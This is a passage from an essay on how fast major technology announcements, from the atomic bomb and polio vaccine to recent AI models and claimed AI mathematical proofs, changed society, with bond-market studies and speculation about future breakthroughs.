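The remaining obstacle is technical difficulty. Biology is hard to predict, and a change that makes a pathogen more harmful in one respect may also make it spread less easily. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, yet its attempts at biological attacks in the 1990s failed to cause mass casualties. Governments have far greater resources, but a contagious weapon could easily spread to their own people. AI advice might make biological weapons easier to develop, so past failures offer only limited reassurance.

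These obstacles make an engineered pandemic unlikely in any particular year, but biotechnology still seems the most likely of the three technologies to harm most people's health overnight. A natural virus may be even more likely to do so, since there have been several natural influenza pandemics since 1918.

Even an uncontrolled epidemic would take about ten weeks to grow from one infection to a billion, which is 30 doublings, at the speed Sanche and colleagues estimated for Wuhan. The last ten doublings, from a million infections to a billion, would take only about 24 days. People who paid no attention until a million others were infected would experience the rest as an overnight change.

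## Which announcements shook the world and which changed it

News also spreads without anyone adopting it, and it travels faster than any virus. Within a day of an announcement, most of the world can know that one bomb has destroyed a city or that a laboratory has cloned a sheep. Four questions help to predict whether much else will change soon:

- Was the announcement true?
- Could other people repeat the result cheaply?
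- Did the means of using it already exist?
- Who could block it?

| Announcement | True? | Cheap to repeat? | Means of use ready? | Who could block it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, August 1945 | Yes | No | Yes | Only the US government |
| Polio vaccine, April 1955 | Yes | Yes, for drug companies | Mostly | Regulators |
| Cold fusion, March 1989 | No | Cheap to try | No | Nobody needed to |
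| Dolly the sheep, February 1997 | Yes | No | Partly, on farms | Governments |
| Draft human genome, June 2000 | Yes, with gaps | Not for about ten years | No | Patent holders, to some extent |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Yes | Cheap to use, costly to copy | Yes | Governments and employers |
| LK-99, July 2023 | No | Cheap to try | No | Nobody needed to |
| DeepSeek's R1 model, January 2025 | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Governments, in part |

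### The bomb and the vaccine

President Truman announced the atomic bomb on 6 August 1945, sixteen hours after an American aircraft dropped one on Hiroshima. A second bomb destroyed much of Nagasaki on 9 August, and Japan announced its surrender on 15 August. Historians still argue about how much the bombs contributed to the surrender, because the Soviet Union had also declared war on Japan on 8 August. Even so, of the announcements in the table, this one came closest to changing the political order overnight.

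This speed came from years of preparation, not from the jump in explosive power. Truman was announcing a finished weapon, more than six years after chemists in Berlin discovered that uranium atoms could split. By then the United States had built the factories, trained the crews and captured islands within range of Japan.

In 1946, a year after Hiroshima, the United States still had only about nine atomic bombs. The Soviet Union tested its first in 1949, and by 1955 the Americans had more than 2,000 warheads and the Soviets about 200. Newspapers in 1945 had promised cheap atomic power, but ten years later Americans got practically none of their electricity from it. Nuclear fission changed war faster than it changed energy because air forces already had bombers to carry the weapons, while nuclear power stations still had to be built.

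The polio vaccine was the closest medicine came to a sudden success. On 12 April 1955 Thomas Francis of the University of Michigan reported that Jonas Salk's vaccine was 80 to 90 per cent effective against paralytic polio, after a trial involving about 1.8 million children. Church bells rang, and the federal government licensed the vaccine the same day. A charity had already paid manufacturers to make millions of doses, as governments later did with Covid-19 vaccines.

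| Year | Reported polio cases in the United States |
|---|---|
| 1952 | 57,879 |
| 1954 | 38,476 |
| 1955 | 28,985 |
| 1956 | 15,140 |
| 1957 | 5,485 |
| 1959 | 8,425 |
| 1961 | 1,312 |
| 1965 | 72 |

Polio cases in 1956 were 61 per cent lower than in 1954, and by 1965 they were 99.8 per cent lower. Some of the early fall may have been luck, since numbers varied a lot from year to year. Cases rose in 1959, when many young children, especially in poor neighbourhoods, still had no protection. Much of the later fall came after doctors switched to Albert Sabin's oral vaccine.

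The rush also did harm. One manufacturer, Cutter Laboratories, sold doses containing live virus, which paralysed about 200 people and killed ten. The government briefly stopped vaccinations that May while it checked the other manufacturers.

Even in 1952, the worst year, only about 1 American in 2,700 caught polio. The vaccine therefore had little effect on most people's health, but it relieved almost every parent of a fear that returned each summer.

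### Claims that failed in other laboratories

On 23 March 1989 the chemists Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann told reporters in Utah that they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar at room temperature. They had passed electricity through heavy water with a palladium electrode and measured more heat than chemical reactions could explain. If they were right, the world had a nearly limitless source of energy that fitted on a table.

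The equipment was cheap, so laboratories around the world tried it within weeks. A few thought they had succeeded, then found mistakes in their measurements. Physicists also noticed that Pons and Fleischmann were in good health, although one watt of ordinary fusion of this kind should release about a trillion neutrons a second, enough to kill anyone who stood a metre away for an hour.

Most physicists had stopped believing the cold fusion claim by early May, and a US government panel found no convincing evidence for it that November. Utah had meanwhile committed $5 million to a research institute, which closed in 1991. Ten years after the announcement, a small group of enthusiasts still worked on cold fusion, but nobody had used it to power anything.

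The claim about LK-99 collapsed even faster. In July 2023 researchers in South Korea reported that this grey compound of lead, copper, phosphorus and oxygen was a superconductor at room temperature and ordinary pressure. Anyone with a furnace could make a sample in a few days, and amateurs posted their attempts online. Chinese researchers traced the apparent drop in resistance to an impurity, copper sulphide. A German team then grew pure crystals and found that they hardly conducted electricity. The excitement lasted less than four weeks, and in the more than three years since, nobody has found a good reason to revive it.

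Even if the claims about LK-99 had been true, the material would have taken a long time to matter. The ceramic superconductor announced in 1987 was real, but nearly forty years later, ordinary metal still carries almost all the world's electricity.

Others found both mistakes quickly because the work was easy to repeat. A claim that many people have tested for a month without finding a mistake therefore deserves far more confidence than one that only its discoverers can test.

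### Dolly and the draft genome

Dolly was the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Ian Wilmut's team in Scotland had tried 277 times to produce her. Commentators discussed armies of identical people, and nine days after the story broke, President Clinton banned federal funding for human cloning.

Nobody could have cloned many people anyway. Cloning one sheep took 277 attempts. Even at the same success rate in humans, one baby would require about 28 women to donate ten eggs each. About seventeen months after the announcement, a team in Hawaii reported cloning dozens of mice, which settled any doubt that the method worked. Ten years after the announcement, breeders were cloning a few valuable farm animals, but there was no verified human clone, and many countries had banned attempts to produce one.

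The cloning of Dolly the sheep mainly influenced scientists. Her birth showed that an adult cell still contains the instructions for a whole animal and that something in an egg can switch them back on. Shinya Yamanaka went looking for what does this, and his search led to the reprogramming genes now in trials against ageing.

In June 2000 Clinton announced a draft of the human genome, which he said would revolutionise the treatment of "most, if not all, human diseases". Francis Collins, who led the public project, expected doctors to diagnose genetic risks within ten years and treatments to start arriving about five years later.

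A year later, scientists had published the draft, but patients had noticed almost nothing. Ten years later, Nina Paynter and colleagues in Boston tested 101 genetic variants associated with heart disease on about 19,000 women. The variants did not help predict who would fall ill, and asking about family history worked better.

The cost of reading a genome fell from about $100 million in 2001 to about $30,000 near the end of 2010, halving roughly every nine months. But a sequence is only a list of letters, so researchers had to compare the genomes of hundreds of thousands of people to learn what most of the differences did, and then develop drugs in the usual way. Later results include cancer drugs matched to a tumour's mutations and faster diagnosis of rare diseases, so Clinton's promise now looks premature and exaggerated but not foolish.

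### Effects that come before the technology

People act on what they expect a technology to do, so an announcement can affect society before the technology does. Investors react first. In March 2000 Clinton and the British prime minister, Tony Blair, said that everyone should have free access to the raw genome sequence. Investors feared for companies' patents, and biotechnology shares lost about $50 billion in two days, although no law had changed.

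ChatGPT caused a long investment boom. The model behind it was only modestly better than ones that programmers had been able to use for two years, but the public had never had such an easy way to try one. Within two months of its release, Microsoft agreed to invest a reported $10 billion in OpenAI. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for AI, more than tripled in value during 2023.

The measured effects on the wider economy were much smaller. After a year, some firms had suffered badly, including the homework company Chegg, which lost nearly half its value in one day after admitting that students were turning to ChatGPT. But national productivity figures showed no clear change, and only about one in five American firms uses AI now. The effects after ten years can't be assessed until 2032.

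Investors can also misread a true announcement. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivalled OpenAI's best public reasoning model on several tests, and let anyone download it. DeepSeek had said that the final training run for the model R1 was built on cost about $5.6 million. On 27 January, investors who thought AI might no longer need so many expensive chips sold Nvidia shares, and the company lost 17 per cent of its value, or about $590 billion, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then.

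The $5.6 million left out salaries, earlier experiments and the price of the chips. Cheaper AI could also increase spending on chips. If a task costs a tenth as much and people do it twenty times as often, total spending doubles. Nvidia's shares reached a new record that June. A year after the announcement, DeepSeek's model was widely copied, but the fall in chip sales that investors feared had not happened.

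Career choices respond more slowly, and the effects last longer. An American student who started medical school in 2016 would have become a radiologist in about 2025 or 2026. If enough students had believed Geoffrey Hinton's warning that AI was about to replace radiologists, hospitals would now be short of radiologists, whether or not AI could do their work.

Fear can block a technology before it causes harm. Governments restricted human cloning while it was still hypothetical. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority made OpenAI withdraw ChatGPT from the country for about four weeks over privacy concerns, although the service had more than a hundred million users elsewhere.

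Military planners have the strongest reason to act early, because waiting for proof could be fatal. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin set up a special committee with almost unlimited resources to build a Soviet bomb. His scientists had been working on one since 1943, and spies had supplied many details, but the most valuable information came from the explosion, which showed that the bomb worked. The announcement helped start an arms race four years before the Soviet Union had a weapon.

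### Bond markets and new AI models

Share prices are a poor guide to whether investors expect AI to transform society, because they also depend on which companies will make the profits. Bond yields, the interest rates at which governments and companies borrow, avoid part of this problem. In a simple model:

real interest rate ≈ impatience + *γ* × expected growth + yearly chance of an extreme outcome

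Here *γ* measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. People who expect to be much richer next year have less reason to save, so it takes a higher interest rate to persuade them. Savings would be worthless if humans went extinct or if abundance made money useless, so people who expect either outcome also want more interest. News of faster AI progress should therefore push yields up.

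In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) found the opposite. The July 2026 version of their paper covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields on long-term US government bonds fell around these dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

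To check whether this was chance, the economists picked random dates in the same years and repeated the calculation 5,000 times. After allowing for the number of bonds they tested, they found that a result this strong would occur by chance about 4 per cent of the time in the period from three weeks before a release to three weeks after. With six weeks on each side, the figure was about 13 per cent, which is weak evidence.

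The result is clearer for the 17 releases that made AI seem to be progressing faster. Andrews and Farboodi identified them by checking whether forecasters on Metaculus, a website for predicting future events, had come to expect general AI sooner. The chance figures for these releases were 0.7 per cent and 4 per cent. The other 13 releases had no reliable effect.

If *γ* is 2, the average release either lowered expected growth by about 0.049 percentage points a year or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.098 points. The second figure is twice the first because the model multiplies growth by two. Both explanations are a little odd, because they require better AI to make people expect slower growth or fewer extremes.

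*U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, by Lustig, Kung and Paron, suggests that growth expectations may have risen after all. Faster growth would increase tax revenue and make government debt safer, so investors would accept less interest on it. That could partly explain why Treasury yields fell, but corporate bond yields fell too, and the price of insurance against an American default hardly moved. Another possibility is that AI gains go mostly to rich households, which save more and so buy more bonds.

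Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, repeated the exercise and added open models, which anyone can download, such as DeepSeek's. Yields rose by roughly 0.1 percentage points around the median open release. When he combined open and closed models, the total effect was hard to distinguish from zero.

The longer measurement periods also overlap. Each covers 61 trading days, and 16 of the 30 release dates were in 2025, so an average trading day that year fell within about four periods at once. Andrews and Farboodi adjust for the overlap by assuming that each release has the same effect and that the effects add up, but they acknowledge that this adjustment is imperfect.

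These studies are decent evidence that bond investors pay attention to new AI models, but very weak evidence about what those investors expect. They don't show investors preparing for a sudden transformation. In the simple model, interest rates would rise by 32 percentage points if people became sure that annual growth would rise from 3 per cent to 19 per cent, the rate in Christiano's slow takeoff. The same studies found no consistent movement in Nvidia's shares or the American stock market, so the crash after DeepSeek's release was far from typical.

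### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September 2026. The company's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with the words that Franzen (2026) uses as his title, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*. OpenAI's charter defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

The most striking evidence was Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games in which a player has to work out the rules and the goal. Humans can solve essentially all of them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard software, at a cost of $26,000. That software lets a model keep notes it chooses to write. Astra scored 99.9 per cent with different software that also preserved its internal reasoning between moves.

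Both figures are real. The lower one is fairer for comparing companies, and the higher one may be a better guide to what customers can get from the model. ARC Prize doesn't consider either proof of AGI, because the games are closed worlds with fixed rules.

Astra did less well on tests closer to office work. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that it completed 72.6 per cent of tasks on a test of computer use, 59.3 per cent on a test of realistic office tasks and 41.4 per cent on a test of automating workflows with many steps. Its predecessor completed 65.7 per cent on the computer test and took 75 minutes a task, compared with Astra's 40.

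These scores matter because jobs consist of many tasks. If a job needed five tasks in a row, each with an independent 72.6 per cent chance of success, Astra would complete all five only about one time in five. In practice it could correct some of its mistakes, or a person could, but then that person would have to stay involved.

In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) calls the model impressive and probably a real advance, but says nobody outside OpenAI knows how robust its abilities are. Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, nevertheless declared that AGI had arrived, which looks premature by OpenAI's definition of AGI.

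Astra was easy to try, since customers already had computers and many had OpenAI accounts. OpenAI was the company most able to block it, and limited its most dangerous hacking abilities to approved users. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that safety concerns later forced OpenAI to abandon the planned release of an improved version.

### Hundreds of proofs at once

Five days after releasing Astra, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that an unreleased system had proved that a smooth flow can break down under the equations for fluid flow. Mathematicians had been unable to settle this question for about 90 years.

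According to Toyo Keizai's *研究活動はAIに奪われるのか､それとも加速するのか*, about 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* describes 722 papers that OpenAI released on 6 October, arranged in 372 groups, from attempts at about 4,000 problems. The average result took far less computation, equivalent to about three hours' thinking by OpenAI's ChatGPT Pro service. These problems were presumably easier, but the reduction is still remarkable.

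Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated one paper and two others that depended on it. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), about 42 per cent of the main results came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the work to be correct or fixable, but worries about the roughly 58 per cent without Lean proofs.

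A computer check proves only the statement in the code, which may differ from the one in the paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge found such a mismatch in the Navier–Stokes work. Hansen thinks the code probably solves the problem, but by a different proof from the one OpenAI wrote up.

Outsiders can check these results but can't repeat the process that produced them. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland says people should treat the claim that one agent solved a problem from one prompt as unverified until OpenAI releases the model. He also wants to see the thousands of failures.

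Mathematicians disagree about how much they have gained. Michael Douglas of Harvard spoke of a new era, but Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the writing AI slop. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University says the 166-page Navier–Stokes proof "doesn't teach us much" until somebody rewrites it. Engineers already use the equations, and knowing that a solution can break down in principle doesn't help them design better aircraft.

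A later result has the same limitation. In November five physicists accepted an AI proof that Yang–Mills theory, which describes three of nature's four forces, has a sound mathematical basis. In Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the physicist Edward Witten calls the proof a "very important milestone" but doubts it will change how physicists work, since they already trusted the theory. Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that OpenAI established only a weak kind of existence, which the official statement of the prize problem excludes.

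Better algorithms could reach the public sooner. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that on 24 November OpenAI claimed a faster Fourier transform, a calculation that phones, scanners and radar use constantly. It would cut the number of steps for *n* data points from about *n* × log *n* to *n* × √(log *n*). For a million points, log *n* is about 20 and its square root about 4.5, so it might be roughly 4.5 times faster.

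If the new method were that much faster, software companies could send it to billions of devices in an update. But the formula ignores how long each step takes and the time spent moving data around the chip. OpenAI also claimed to have found the best possible method for multiplying large tables of numbers, which AI does all the time. Since the 1980s, programmers have known methods that are far faster in theory than the ones they use, but these would be worth using only for tables much too large for any computer. The proofs don't show whether the new methods will avoid that problem.

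### Anthropic's enzyme

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude model had discovered a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that 950 agents spent 21 hours searching genetic databases for unusual versions of an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. One agent noticed a repeating pattern beside the gene for such an enzyme, a little like the repeats that led to the discovery of CRISPR. Anthropic says this kind of search can take an experienced scientist weeks or months.

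Amodei wrote that the system might be a new way to edit genes, and shares in gene-editing companies fell. But nobody yet knows what the system does. The first CRISPR treatment was approved 36 years after scientists first saw CRISPR's repeated DNA sequences. Even if every stage went five times faster for the new system, a treatment would take about seven years.

The discovery may also not have been new. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist in Copenhagen, says in The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) that his team had studied the system for four years and shared unpublished findings with Claude. He fears that Anthropic used them to train later models. Anthropic denies training Claude on users' conversations, and NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* says there is no established evidence that it used his work.

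If both accounts are true, Claude found in a day something that specialists had also considered worth years of study. That would still be useful, and other laboratories could repeat the search cheaply because the databases exist, but a faster search would not shorten the laboratory experiments.

### Three announcements that nobody has made

The same questions can help with announcements that would matter much more than these. The table assumes that each one is true.

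| Announcement | After a day | After a year | After ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A drug slows human ageing | Share prices move and clinics fill with enquiries | Millions may take it, with little effect on deaths | Older users die at clearly lower rates |
| An assembler works | Governments try to verify it and armed forces go on alert | Anything from grams of machines to a new military balance | Too uncertain to predict |
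| AI can do any job done at a computer | Investors, workers and governments react to the claim | Some online industries change completely | Most computer work could be automatic |

If a drug halved the speed of ageing, researchers would need years of trials to show it, so the final announcement would probably confirm earlier hints. Judging by past announcements, investors would react on the first day by buying shares in the manufacturer and selling shares in companies that pay pensions for life.

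Supply after a year would depend on whether the drug was already on the market. If it were a cheap old diabetes pill, doctors could prescribe it the same week. If it were new, the weight-loss drug Wegovy would be a reasonable precedent. American regulators approved Wegovy in June 2021, demand soon exceeded supply, and the shortage lasted until early 2025. A survey by the health research group KFF found that about one American adult in eight had tried a drug of that type by May 2024.

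An adult's risk of dying doubles about every eight years, so after one year on the drug the risk would be about 4 per cent lower than without it, and after ten years about 35 per cent lower. Even if everybody alive started on the first day, the drug would prevent only about 1.3 million of the 60 million deaths in the first year.

All of that extrapolates from evidence, but how people would behave is conjecture. They might save more, retire later or delay having children as soon as they believed the result, long before the population was any older. They might also be furious if only the rich could get the drug, and that anger could affect politics within months.

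A working assembler is much harder to judge, because there is no evidence about how fast one would copy itself. Drexler's design would have weighed about 2 × 10^−14 grams, so it would have to double about 65 times to produce a tonne. That would take 18 hours if each copy took 1,000 seconds, as he estimated, about nine weeks if each took a day, and 15 months if each took a week. At the slowest of these rates, the owners would have about 90 grams of assemblers after a year and no obvious way to use them for conquest.

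Other governments wouldn't know which case they faced. Stalin's response to Hiroshima suggests that they would start or expand their own programmes within weeks. For the same reason, they might be tempted to attack the laboratory before it could make weapons. An assembler might therefore transform the political order even if it never built anything useful. This is conjecture about human decisions, but it doesn't depend on fast copying.

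Cold fusion shows the risk of believing such an announcement too soon. A laboratory could settle doubts about an assembler by giving samples to outsiders, but it would then be giving away a machine that copies itself. The laboratory would therefore have a good reason to keep the proof secret, and governments would have to decide what to do without seeing it.

AI that can do any job done at a computer would probably arrive amid an argument like the one that followed Astra. Companies would claim to have it before everyone agreed that they did, and employers would need to see it complete whole projects before they trusted it. On the first day, the people most affected would be those whose investments or plans depended on whether the claims were true.

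In 2020 the economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated that people could do 37 per cent of American jobs entirely from home. That is about 60 million jobs, and it is a rough guide to how many need only a computer. Suppose, for illustration, that the available data centres could at first replace five million full-time workers, and that this number doubled every year. It would take 3.6 years to reach 60 million, even if every employer wanted to switch immediately. A more efficient program could shorten that to months by doing more work on the same chips.

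The evidence on adoption suggests that software, translation and other online services would change first, and banks, courts and hospitals much later. We can only guess whether most of the 60 million people would lose their jobs, because lower prices might create more demand, governments might protect some occupations, and people might prefer a human for work that AI could do equally well. Ten years would be enough to build many more data centres and possibly many robots, so forecasts based on today's economy would become unreliable well before then.

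The owner could also keep the AI secret, a choice the makers of ChatGPT and the polio vaccine didn't really have, because an AI this capable could be worth more that way. A company could use it for its own research, trading or software instead of selling it, and employers, regulators and rivals couldn't block what they didn't know about. The public announcement might then come a year or more after the technology had started to have its largest effects.
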